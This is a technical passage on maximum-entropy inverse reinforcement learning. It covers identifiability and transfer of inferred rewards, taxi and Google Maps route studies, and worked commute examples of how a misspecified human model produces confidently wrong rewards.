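For the 22 features of the Pittsburgh road network, with ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to about 1,360 journeys. Doubling the number of features, K, to 44 adds only about 140, because K appears inside a logarithm. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with margin methods and with models that normalise choices separately at each state, whose guarantees scale linearly with the number of features. To address the remaining uncertainty, they cite Dudík and Schapire's result that allowing the averages to match only approximately is equivalent to penalising large weights, which makes the program less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

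An accurate average doesn't guarantee an accurate weight. If every turn on the map has a traffic light, we can't tell whether the driver dislikes turns or lights, however many journeys we observe. The short commute doesn't have this problem, and the precision depends on how much the driver's journey times vary. The variance of those times is 2.3, so the standard error of the penalty after n mornings is about 1/√(2.3n), or 0.07 after 100 mornings and 0.03 after 400.

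Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. They measure the error by its effect on predicted behaviour, so confusing turns with traffic lights does not count as an error. They also show that when the model is correct and the outcome of each action is certain, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

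*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) drops the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to estimate the probability of each action in each state. It then uses regression to turn the logarithms of those probabilities into a reward. Because many rewards fit, the user has to supply a convention, for example that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the recovered reward is at most

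C / (1 − γ) × [ε + √(d₁/n) + √(d₂/(pn))].

Here n is the number of recorded steps, γ is the discount factor, and d₁ and d₂ measure the complexity of the regression and the classifier. C is larger when the record covers the relevant states and actions poorly, and ε is the error that remains because the regression can't represent the true values exactly. Finally, p is the smallest probability with which the person takes any action. If p drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the classifier's contribution to the bound grows tenfold. The driver who hardly ever errs has such a small p, so in practice a program may have to keep the estimated probabilities artificially away from zero.

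As the number of trajectories grows, every term in the bound except the one in ε tends to zero, but convergence can be slow. In a simulated task, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.66 with 200 trajectories and 0.73 with 2,500. However, doing nothing, the action that fixes the convention, was also more common in the larger sample.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence rates for a different convention, which uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from all those that fit. Either convention makes the answer unique, but that answer is the person's own reward only if the convention is true of that person.

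### Two guarantees that don't need a correct model

The results so far assume that people choose as the model says. Two others hold even if they don't.

Because the fitted policy matches the person's feature expectations, it earns the same average reward as the person under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features, as Abbeel and Ng showed. Suppose our commuter enjoys driving, gaining one point per minute, but takes short routes out of habit and averages 11 minutes. The method will infer a penalty for minutes, which is the opposite of the truth. But a car that follows the fitted probabilities will still average 11 minutes and earn 11 points per trip, just as the commuter does.

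The guarantee applies only to the policy that matches the averages. A car that uses the inferred penalty to choose the best route will take the 10-minute road every day and earn 10 points, the lowest possible score. If the inferred reward were right, choosing the best route would improve on the driver's score, but feature matching alone gives no reason to expect that improvement.

The features must also include everything that affects the driver's choice. Suppose the 15-minute road has a toll, so the driver never takes it and splits mornings evenly between the other two. A model whose only feature is travel time matches the driver's average of 11 minutes but predicts that the driver takes the toll road on 9% of mornings.

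The other guarantee is that, for given averages, maximum-entropy forecasts have the smallest worst-case loss. Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* credits this result to Grünwald and Dawid. The guarantee depends on the averages staying the same. If a driver's habits change and their average rises from 11 minutes to 13, the forecaster's loss rises from 0.86 to 1.65. Giving each route a probability of one third would have kept the loss at 1.10.

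### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with a correct model and unlimited data, the estimate converges only to some reward that generates the data, and there are many of these. *Potential shaping* produces one family of them. It moves value between earlier and later steps by changing the reward r for going from state s to state s′ into

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns any number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Along a path these additions cancel, because each step takes away what the step before it added. Only the starting state's number remains, and it is the same for every path from there.

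The 12-minute and 15-minute routes of the short commute share a stretch to a junction. Suppose the driver loses one point per minute and the discount factor is 1. We can set Φ to 20 at the junction and zero at home and the office.

| Road | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office, direct | −10 | −10 |
| Home to junction | −4 | +16 |
| Junction to office, shorter road | −8 | −28 |
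| Junction to office, longer road | −11 | −31 |

The three routes total −10, −12 and −15 under both rewards. So a driver with the shaped reward, who loves the first stretch and hates the rest, takes each route exactly as often as a driver who only dislikes travelling.

The earlier estimate of 0.397 per minute avoided this ambiguity only by assuming that the reward depends on minutes alone. That assumption excludes the shaped numbers, which aren't proportional to minutes. If it is wrong, the estimate is less precise than it appears.

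A reward can also change without affecting behaviour when actions have uncertain results. The motorway takes 8 minutes when clear and 30 when jammed, with equal probability, so its expected reward is −19. The expected reward would be the same if the driver lost 30 points on clear mornings and 8 in jams. The driver chooses before seeing the traffic, so the choice depends only on the average. Skalse and colleagues use the term "redistribution over next states" for a change like this, which alters the rewards for individual outcomes but not the expected reward for the action.

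They prove that potential shaping and redistribution, alone or together, are the only changes to the reward that leave the behaviour of a maximum-causal-entropy person the same. The same is true of a Boltzmann-rational person. (Both results take the rationality parameter as known.)

This ambiguity doesn't matter in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected total reward, and redistribution adds nothing, so neither can change the policy ordering, the ranking of all policies from worst to best. By contrast, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that perfectly optimal behaviour determines which policies are best but leaves the ranking of the others open, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

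We hardly need inverse reinforcement learning to rank policies in the original environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the logarithm of each action's probability can serve as the reward. On the short commute, the driver takes the direct road with probability 0.63, so its reward is −0.46. The road to the junction gets −0.99, and the two roads beyond it get −0.27 and −1.46. The total rewards for the three routes are therefore −0.46, −1.26 and −2.45. The gaps between these totals are 0.397 times the gaps in minutes, as they should be.

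This also means that a good fit is no evidence for the human model if the reward can take any form. Using the logarithms of the action probabilities as the reward reproduces any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability, however the person chooses.

### When the environment changes

The log-probability reward works only while the map stays the same. Suppose roadworks divert the direct road, so that after 10 minutes it reaches the junction instead of the office. Both roads from home now lead to the junction, one in 10 minutes and the other in 4. A driver who dislikes travelling should take the 4-minute road. But the log-probability reward is higher for the 10-minute road, at −0.46 against −0.99, because the value for that road still includes the benefit of arriving at the office.

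Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. With the shaped rewards in the table and a discount factor of 0.9 per road, the route through the junction is worth 16 − 0.9 × 28, or −9.2, which is better than the direct road's −10. With the original rewards and the same discount factor, the route through the junction is worth −11.2, which is worse than the direct road. Inferring a reward with the wrong discount factor causes a related problem.

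*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no guarantee of transfer is possible from a single environment, however small the change in the dynamics. Under either change, of dynamics or of discount factor, some of the rewards that fit the data are as far apart as two rewards can be in the new setting. (For the discount factor, the person's actions must make some difference to what happens next.)

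The motorway example shows how a tiny change can matter so much. If we subtract 1,000 points from the reward for a clear run and add 1,000 to the reward for a jam, the adjustments cancel when jams occur on exactly half of mornings. If jams occur on 51% of mornings, the adjustments raise the motorway's expected reward from −19.2 to +0.8, which makes it look far better than a 12-minute back street.

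The theorem concerns the worst case, and it is fair to object that nobody has such a reward. A program that penalises large rewards, or that is told drivers care about minutes, would never select this one, but the assurance then comes from that extra assumption and not from the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues also note that the result for new dynamics relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. Allowing it to depend only on the state and the action rules out redistribution but hides part of the problem, because the motorway's reward becomes a fixed −19, which is correct only where half of all mornings have jams.

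### Watching the same person in several environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the difficulty to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. A forecaster who fits people's decision rules under one government policy will mispredict their behaviour under another, because the rules change with the policy. To predict the new behaviour, the forecaster needs to know what people want.

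They show exactly what is missing. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any list of state values v, exactly one reward function of states and actions produces both:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ is 1 divided by the rationality parameter. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 80 independent numbers. The 20 state values remain unknown.

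A second environment adds another 80 numbers about the same 100 rewards. The roadworks on the short commute show how this helps. Before the diversion, the log-odds of taking the direct road over the road to the junction are 0.53, which combines the difference between the two roads with the value of being at the junction. After the diversion, both roads lead to the junction, so its value cancels. The driver now takes the 4-minute road about eleven times as often as the 10-minute one, and the log-odds are −2.38, which depends only on the difference between the roads. Subtracting the earlier log-odds from these gives the junction a value of −2.91.

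The shorter road beyond the junction has a log-probability of −0.27. Adding −2.91 gives −3.18, which is 8 minutes at −0.397 per minute. The driver's behaviour no longer fits a reward that is very high for the first stretch and very low for the second.

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of shaping. The reward cannot be identified if shaping it differently in the two environments can produce the same new reward in both.

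The environments have to differ enough to be useful in practice. Suppose the diversion affects only one trip in a hundred, at random, after the driver has chosen the direct road. The log-odds then change by a hundredth of the junction's value. To recover that value, we multiply the change by 100, which also multiplies any error in the estimated probabilities by 100. Cao and colleagues warn of this instability, which gets worse as the two environments become more alike.

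Observing behaviour in several environments can also resolve redistribution. Suppose jams occur on half of all mornings in one town and a tenth in another, and we infer from behaviour that the motorway is worth −19 in the first and −10.2 in the second. The only values that fit both towns are −8 for a clear run and −30 for a jam.

Differences in patience can reveal the reward, just as differences in roads can. Cao and colleagues show this for people with the same reward but different discount factors, because they weigh the present against the future differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies this case, along with groups of three environments. The observer must know the discount factors and be right that everyone shares one reward.

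When a task has a deadline, an observer can sometimes separate immediate rewards from future ones by comparing early and late choices. With one step left, a person's choice reflects the immediate reward and the value of where they finish. With more steps left, it also reflects what they could do later. The comparison can work if the observer knows the value of each finishing point and the reward for a step is the same at any time. Cao and colleagues show that it fails when a person can only alternate between two groups of states, because adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other changes no decision.

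### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so the observer's choice of environments matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses from a fixed list of environments with the same reward but different dynamics. This is practical where the environment is easy to change, for example in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

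The program first goes through the listed environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward weights. It then calculates how strongly behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the weights that are still uncertain, and takes the next demonstration from the environment with the strongest response. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the shortfall of policies computed from the estimated reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, even in the worst environment on the list. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. In an environment that isn't on the list, there may be a further error that more demonstrations can't remove. If none of the available roads has a toll, for instance, the driver's choices can't show how much the driver minds paying one.

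Villin and colleagues tested the approach on 100 random mazes with rewards at three goals. When the program chose the mazes itself, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the simulated person wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than any other.

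In another test, they learned from 100 demonstrations in artificial environments with 20 states, then measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 new environments. The shortfall was 0.13 when active selection chose from a varied list of environments, and 0.20 when they took the environments in turn. A reward learned in a single environment had a shortfall of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for behavioural cloning from one environment. In this test, then, a reward learned in a single environment transferred less well than a copied policy, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better.

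Active selection gave no advantage when all the environments on the list revealed the same information. The version without a warm-up also did slightly better than the version the theorem covers, so the theory is stricter than it needs to be. All the demonstrations came from simulated people who followed the maximum causal entropy model exactly, and the program was given their rationality parameter. Villin and colleagues extend their bounds to people who depart from the model, with an extra error proportional to how far those people fall short of the behaviour the model predicts.

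## How well has it worked on real human behaviour?

The guarantees in the last section mostly apply to people who choose the way the model assumes. The first large test on people who might choose differently was the taxi study that Ziebart and colleagues published with the method in 2008.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded the GPS positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the recordings to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips because they covered fewer than ten segments, went in circles or had too noisy a signal. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to fit the reward and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

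The 22 features measure a route's mileage on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, and count how often it goes straight or makes each kind of turn. The same weights apply to all 25 drivers, so the fit doesn't account for differences in their preferences.

Each model predicted the route of every test trip from its start and destination. The simplest model predicts the fastest route, calculated from the speed of each road. Maximum margin planning refines Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule. The action-based model is the Boltzmann-rational one. Ziebart and colleagues scored both its most likely path and the path with the highest total reward under its learned reward function.

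| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model came first on every measure, by margins that were small but statistically significant at the 1% level. Its most likely path is always the one with the highest reward, so the fairest comparison is with the action-based model's highest-reward path. In that comparison, the maximum-entropy model matched about one percentage point more of the distance drivers travelled. Predicting the fastest route, which requires no learning from the drivers, matched 72% of the distance. On 47% of trips, the maximum-entropy model's route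 differed from the driver's by more than a tenth of the distance.

The gap in log probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave the route taken about 2.9 times as much probability on a typical trip. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model over a fixed set of reasonably good routes to save computation. If the reported probabilities also cover only that set, some of the advantage comes from leaving out bad routes.

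They express the learned costs in seconds, counting a mile of interstate as the 55 seconds it takes at 65 miles per hour. They plot a cost for each kind of turn and for a mile of each kind of road, from interstates down to local roads. The model also adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, whatever its length, so 50 extra segments add 70 seconds to a route's cost. This penalises routes made up of many short streets. The features don't include measured travel times, so it is hard to say whether drivers dislike such streets or lose time at the junctions.

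*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up on the same drivers, got better results. It added features for the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports, plus a separate feature for each road segment. The model then matched 82.6% of the route distance, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. It matched 61.0% of trips almost completely. The new features may not explain all of the improvement, because the follow-up used 80% of the trips for training instead of 20%. The model also correctly predicted 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at junctions. The best alternative, which based its predictions on what drivers had previously done after the same few road segments, got 86.2%.

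The method helped less outside driving. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues tested it on the activity diaries of 12,248 people from the American Time Use Survey, measuring how many bits each model needed to encode a person's day. Their model needed 118.3 bits, while a simple model that predicts each activity from the one before needed 122.6. Their model also used people's age and gender and the time of day, which could account for the difference.

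### Google Maps

The largest published application is also about routes. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted rewards to 110 million trips from a two-week period, on a road network with 200 million states. They divided the trips by date into training and evaluation sets. They also split the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each.

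They compared several forms of reward. The simplest is a weighted sum of features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. The largest combines a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every road segment, which comes to about 360 million parameters worldwide.

They also compared human models, including a new one that falls between the existing ones. In the new model, a driver weighs all possible routes for the next *H* steps and assumes the best route after that. When *H* is infinite, this is the maximum-entropy model, and when *H* is 1, it is the Boltzmann-rational model. When *H* is 0, the driver takes the best route, as in maximum margin planning. The new model gave the best results with *H* at 10, and it trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model.

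The main measure is the share of trips on which the driver's route exactly matches the highest-reward route. This is a strict test, since the average car trip covers about 100 road segments. Worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% with a hand-tuned baseline of travel time plus penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward, a relative gain of 15.9%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, where data covered a smaller area, the relative gain was 24.1%.

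Before training the worldwide model, Barnes and colleagues tested every combination in nine metropolitan areas, where the baseline matched 42.7% of car trips:

| Human model | Weighted sum of features | Largest reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route (maximum margin) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| New model | 45.5% | 50.3% |

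A richer reward adds four to five percentage points, while switching among the three noisy human models changes the result by less than half a point. For two-wheelers with the largest reward, the Boltzmann-rational model beats maximum entropy by 55.5% to 54.9%. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the new model does best because people plan carefully nearby and roughly further ahead. The evidence for this is weak, since the new model leads the next-best model by about 0.2 points, with p-values of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

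### Present uses

Maximum entropy remains a standard starting point for inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes many current methods as based on it, and the robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) call inverse reinforcement learning important in many areas of robotics. They also cite a 2025 assessment that it has been very successful at predicting trajectories and guiding self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings. In health, Barnes and colleagues cite a 2019 study of sepsis treatment. Ng and Russell suggested in 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning could help to model how humans and animals learn.

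Travel researchers have moved from modelling taxi routes to modelling whole days of activity. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review work that infers rewards for daily activities from mobile-phone signals and travel surveys. They also describe a 2023 study by Zhao and Liang, who learned a reward from Shanghai taxi routes and predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) treats learned methods of this kind as strong baselines for new work.

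Other applications have little to do with movement. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of how online readers of serial fiction decide after each chapter whether to continue. The researchers set the reward for quitting at zero, which let them separate enjoyment of the current chapter from anticipation of later ones, and then simulated different pricing schemes. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies maximum-entropy fitting to payment fraud, with the fraudsters as the demonstrators. An investigator needs good predictions of what the fraudsters will do and has no wish to help them get what they want.

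Developers often use the same noisy-choice rule to train language models. They show people two answers to a prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the replies. If the answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the assumed probability that a person prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This is the maximum-entropy rule for a single choice between two paths, and it implies that people pick an answer whose reward is one point higher 73% of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this whole stage of training as inverse reinforcement learning. It treats the text so far as the state, the next word or part of a word as the action, and the dynamics as known, because each action just adds to the text. Developers have to learn the reward, the only missing part, from human data.

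### What accurate prediction tests

A model that accurately predicts trips it was not fitted to has found a real regularity in behaviour, but that regularity may not come from what people want. For example, a driver may avoid the motorway because they don't know that the roadworks there ended last year. While they keep avoiding it, a reward that wrongly includes a dislike of motorways will predict their trips well.

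Predicting trips to new destinations is a harder test. A table of what drivers did at each junction fails it, because where a driver turns depends on where they are going. The Pittsburgh model had only 22 weights for the whole city, so it could not have memorised routes. But drivers' systematic mistakes can carry over to new destinations just as their preferences can. If drivers overestimate how long they wait at traffic lights, the fitted model will exaggerate their dislike of lights but still correctly predict that they avoid lights elsewhere.

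A learned reward can be useful without representing a preference. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because it has a large gate. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road, so the program gave that segment a large positive reward and Google Maps began to suggest it. The reward only compensates for the map's error, so if someone corrected the map but kept the reward, the program would overrate the road.

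Predictive accuracy is also weak evidence about which human model is right. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models are almost equally accurate in the Google results, yet inference with each can give very different rewards from the same behaviour, as in the earlier example of one good path against ten worse ones.

Exact route matching is also limited because it checks only the model's top choice. When Barnes and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a separate number for each road segment, the maximum-entropy model's match rate for cars rose from 45.2% to 49.2%. But its average loss (the negative log probability of the route taken) rose from 4.4 to 26.7, because the model had become much worse at predicting how often people take other routes. Those predictions matter because the two drivers who both prefer the avenue differ only in their other choices.

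The Google trips may not reflect free choices, since all of them come from people who were using navigation at the time. Google's own suggestions probably influenced many of the routes, so a reward fitted to them will partly describe the old software. Tran and colleagues make this objection, noting that routes a platform selects need not reveal what the population prefers. Barnes and colleagues themselves accept that, even after careful data cleaning, the program will learn some rewards that don't match users' true preferences.

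### What would test the reward itself

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues say that the quality of a route recommendation is difficult to assess, so they test predictions instead. They also showed 21 student drivers several routes between familiar places and asked which they would take in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. On the most familiar trip, no more than eight students favoured the same route in any situation. When asked what influences their choices, the taxi drivers rated accidents highest, at 4.5 out of 5. The answers helped to decide which features to add. Comparing them with the learned weights would have checked the reward, though imperfectly, since people often can't say how they trade one thing off against another.

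In a cleaner test, researchers give people a goal and compare it with the one inferred from their behaviour, as a study of people playing the video game Lunar Lander did. This works for games and laboratory tasks, but not for behaviour such as commuting, where researchers have no way to look up the true reward.

For commuters, Tran and colleagues recommend fitting the reward before a toll, road closure or change of service, then predicting what people do afterwards without refitting. This is a much better test than predicting withheld trips, because a reward that fits perfectly can still fail when the dynamics change, as Rawat and Rust also warn. Tran and colleagues found little evidence of this kind. Zhao and Liang tested their reward on new destinations, which doesn't show that it would predict well under a new policy or in another city. The work on mobile-phone signals includes some transfer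 tests but little evidence from actual changes in transport policy, and the Pittsburgh study has no such test. Barnes reports that the learned reward produced improvements for users in live experiments, but gives only examples, such as the Nottingham gate, and no figures.

Even a correct prediction of how a driver responds to a toll would not show that the fitted reward is what the driver wants. A driver who wrongly believes that the motorway takes 32 minutes may respond to a toll on the avenue just as a fitted dislike of turns predicts. To distinguish the false belief from a dislike of turns, we would have to tell the driver that the motorway now takes 20 minutes. A driver who only wanted to arrive sooner will switch to the motorway, while one who dislikes turns will stay on the avenue. Neither the Pittsburgh study nor the Google study reports a test like this.

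## What does the method conclude about a person it models wrongly?

The fitting procedure still runs normally and returns a reward when the human model is false. Given the record of a driver with mistaken beliefs, the program adjusts the weights until the predicted and observed averages agree, as it would for anyone else. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether a maximum-likelihood estimate still converges to a limit when the assumed model is wrong, and whether that limit means anything. The estimate does converge, under general conditions that the statistician Huber had already worked out, but the limit does not necessarily equal the quantity the researcher wants to know.

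### The best-fitting wrong reward

A short calculation shows where the estimate ends up. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the general version. Let g be the real probabilities of a person's paths and p the probabilities that the human model predicts for reward weights θ. As the record grows, the average log-probability of a demonstration approaches

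Σ g log p = Σ g log g − KL(g, p).

The first term on the right depends only on how the person behaves, not on θ, so the θ that makes the record most probable is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. The true reward brings the divergence to zero if the human model is right. If the model is wrong, possibly no reward does, and the estimate converges to the reward with the smallest divergence. This is the *best-fitting wrong reward*, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter.

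When each action has one certain result, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that makes the model's feature averages match the person's, whatever the reasons behind the person's behavior. If one driver makes long journeys because they enjoy driving and another makes equally long ones because they misjudge the route, the method infers the same reward for both.

A human model includes assumptions about what the person knows, what they can do and how far ahead they plan. The program holds these assumptions fixed and varies only the reward, so errors in the assumptions lead to errors in the inferred reward. An essay by Steinhardt and Evans (2017) gives several examples. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password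 and resetting it may appear to want to reset it. A person who can't take an action that the observer thinks is available may seem to place a high value on avoiding it.

Researchers can also hold the reward fixed and attribute the discrepancy to something else, such as mistaken beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis that took the reward as known, with one point for winning a game and none for losing. The researchers could then infer servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances, and they attributed poor serve choices to distorted beliefs. If they had assumed correct beliefs and fitted a reward instead, the same serves might have looked like a preference for serving to one side. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and they add that inverse reinforcement learning methods that never estimate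 the dynamics still make it implicitly.

### Two mistaken drivers

The short commute, with routes of 10, 12 and 15 minutes, shows how much a wrong human model can change the inferred reward. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not evidence about real drivers. The true cost is again 0.397 per minute. The observer knows the real journey times and fits only one weight, the cost per minute.

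The first driver follows the maximum-entropy rule on 80% of mornings and picks a route at random on the other 20%. The average is 11 minutes on the ordinary mornings and 12.33 on the random ones, so the overall average is

0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 12.33 = 11.27 minutes.

The observer looks for the cost w at which the model predicts this average:

(10 + 12 exp(−2w) + 15 exp(−5w)) / (1 + exp(−2w) + exp(−5w)) = 11.27.

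The solution is about 0.294. The observer underestimates the driver's dislike of travelling by about a quarter but gets the sign right.

The second driver never picks at random but wrongly believes that the 15-minute route takes 9 minutes. This driver applies the same rule to times of 10, 12 and 9 minutes. Relative to the 10-minute route, the 12-minute route has weight exp(−2 × 0.397), or 0.452, and the slow route has weight exp(0.397), or 1.487. Dividing by the total of 2.939 gives probabilities of 0.340, 0.154 and 0.506. The slow route really takes 15 minutes, so the average journey is

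0.340 × 10 + 0.154 × 12 + 0.506 × 15 = 12.84 minutes.

The cost that reproduces this average is about −0.118 per minute, so the observer concludes that the driver likes long trips, even though the driver wants to arrive sooner.

The results differ because each mistake affects the average travel time differently. A driver with no preference would take each route equally often and average 12.33 minutes. The observer infers that the driver dislikes travelling if the average is below that, and likes it if the average is above. Random choices move the average towards 12.33 minutes but never past it, however common they are. A false belief can move it past 12.33 because the driver keeps taking the same wrong route.

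| Driver | Average minutes | Inferred cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model exactly | 11.00 | 0.397 |
| Picks at random on 20% of mornings | 11.27 | 0.294 |
| Picks at random on 50% of mornings | 11.67 | 0.169 |
| Believes the slow route takes 25 minutes | 10.63 | 0.60 |
| Believes the slow route takes 13 minutes | 11.38 | 0.26 |
| Believes the slow route takes 9 minutes | 12.84 | −0.118 |

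Unsystematic mistakes therefore weaken the inferred preference, while systematic ones can weaken, exaggerate or reverse it. In this example, the inferred preference reverses once the driver believes the slow route takes less than about 10.2 minutes.

A driver who takes the slow route every other morning would soon notice how long it takes, so this belief wouldn't last. But some false beliefs survive experience. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) cite research showing that people tend to underestimate how inertia affects moving objects. They also mention that people operating a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls move it clumsily, which can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal.

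Even random mistakes can mislead the observer if they are not random in the way the model expects. Suppose two of the three routes share a stretch to a junction, and a driver who doesn't care about time tosses a coin at home to choose between that stretch and the 10-minute route. If they reach the junction, they toss again. They take the 10-minute route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, for an average of 11.75 minutes. The observer infers a cost of about 0.15 per minute, though the driver has no preference, because the maximum-entropy model expects an indifferent driver to choose each whole path equally often.

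If the observer misjudges only the rationality parameter, all the inferred weights are rescaled by the same factor, so the observer still learns correctly how many extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid a turn. The error would matter to a car-sharing program that added up the inferred rewards of several passengers, because the wishes of more erratic passengers would count for less.

Skalse and Abate have formally worked out which differences between the real and assumed human models are harmless. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they argue that even very mild differences can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

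### More data and narrower error bars

Here, more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. For the driver with the false belief, the KL divergence from the real behaviour to the model's prediction is 0.07 with the wrong cost of −0.118 and 0.59 with the true cost of 0.397. The gap in log-likelihood therefore grows by about 0.52 each morning in favour of the wrong reward. After ten mornings, a typical record is about 180 times as probable under the wrong reward as under the true one. When the human model was correct, it took 100 mornings to reject a mistaken cost of 0.2 about as strongly.

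Error bars don't reveal the mistake either. After 100 mornings the standard error of the inferred cost is about 0.05, so the true cost is already nearly ten standard errors from the estimate. After 10,000 mornings it is about 0.005, and the estimate has settled on −0.118.

These standard errors already allow for the model being wrong. The ordinary formula takes the spread of journey times from the fitted model, but this driver's times vary more than the model predicts, with a variance of 5.2 instead of 4.3. The *sandwich estimator* in the Stanford notes corrects for this by also using the spread in the recorded times, which raises the standard error after 100 mornings from 0.048 to 0.053 without changing the estimate. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) criticises the correction because it makes little difference when the model is nearly right,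 and when the model is badly wrong, the error bars may improve but they surround a number that is probably meaningless except as a description of the data.

As a description, the value −0.118 could still help someone forecast the driver's fuel consumption on this commute, but it doesn't show what help the driver would appreciate from an assistant.

### Why a good fit gives little warning

The second driver's reward predicts that the driver will take the three routes on 25%, 31% and 44% of mornings, but the real figures are 34%, 15% and 51%. A careful researcher would notice the mismatch and might naturally suppose that the slow route has some attraction besides its length, perhaps a view of the river, and add a feature for it.

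The fit then becomes perfect. The model recovers the true cost of 0.397 per minute and adds a bonus of 2.38 points for taking the slow route. That bonus is worth exactly six minutes of driving, the amount by which the driver underestimates the journey, so the method has mistaken a false belief for a liking for the view. An assistant that maximised this reward would take the slow route every morning, because that route scores −3.57 and the 10-minute route scores −3.97.

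As the log-probability reward showed, a flexible enough reward can fit almost any behaviour this well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that when people don't choose as the model assumes, the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be their actual reward. When the human model is wrong, a restrictive reward at least fits badly, but a flexible one can still fit well, so adding features to improve the fit may make the error harder to see.

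Steinhardt and Evans describe another reason why checking predictions does little to reveal a wrong model, even when no reward fits perfectly. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts the right action on 99% of days. A model with the right goal could be correct every day, but two small errors about how the person goes about the work would lower its accuracy to 98%. Selecting for accuracy would then favor the model with the wrong goal.

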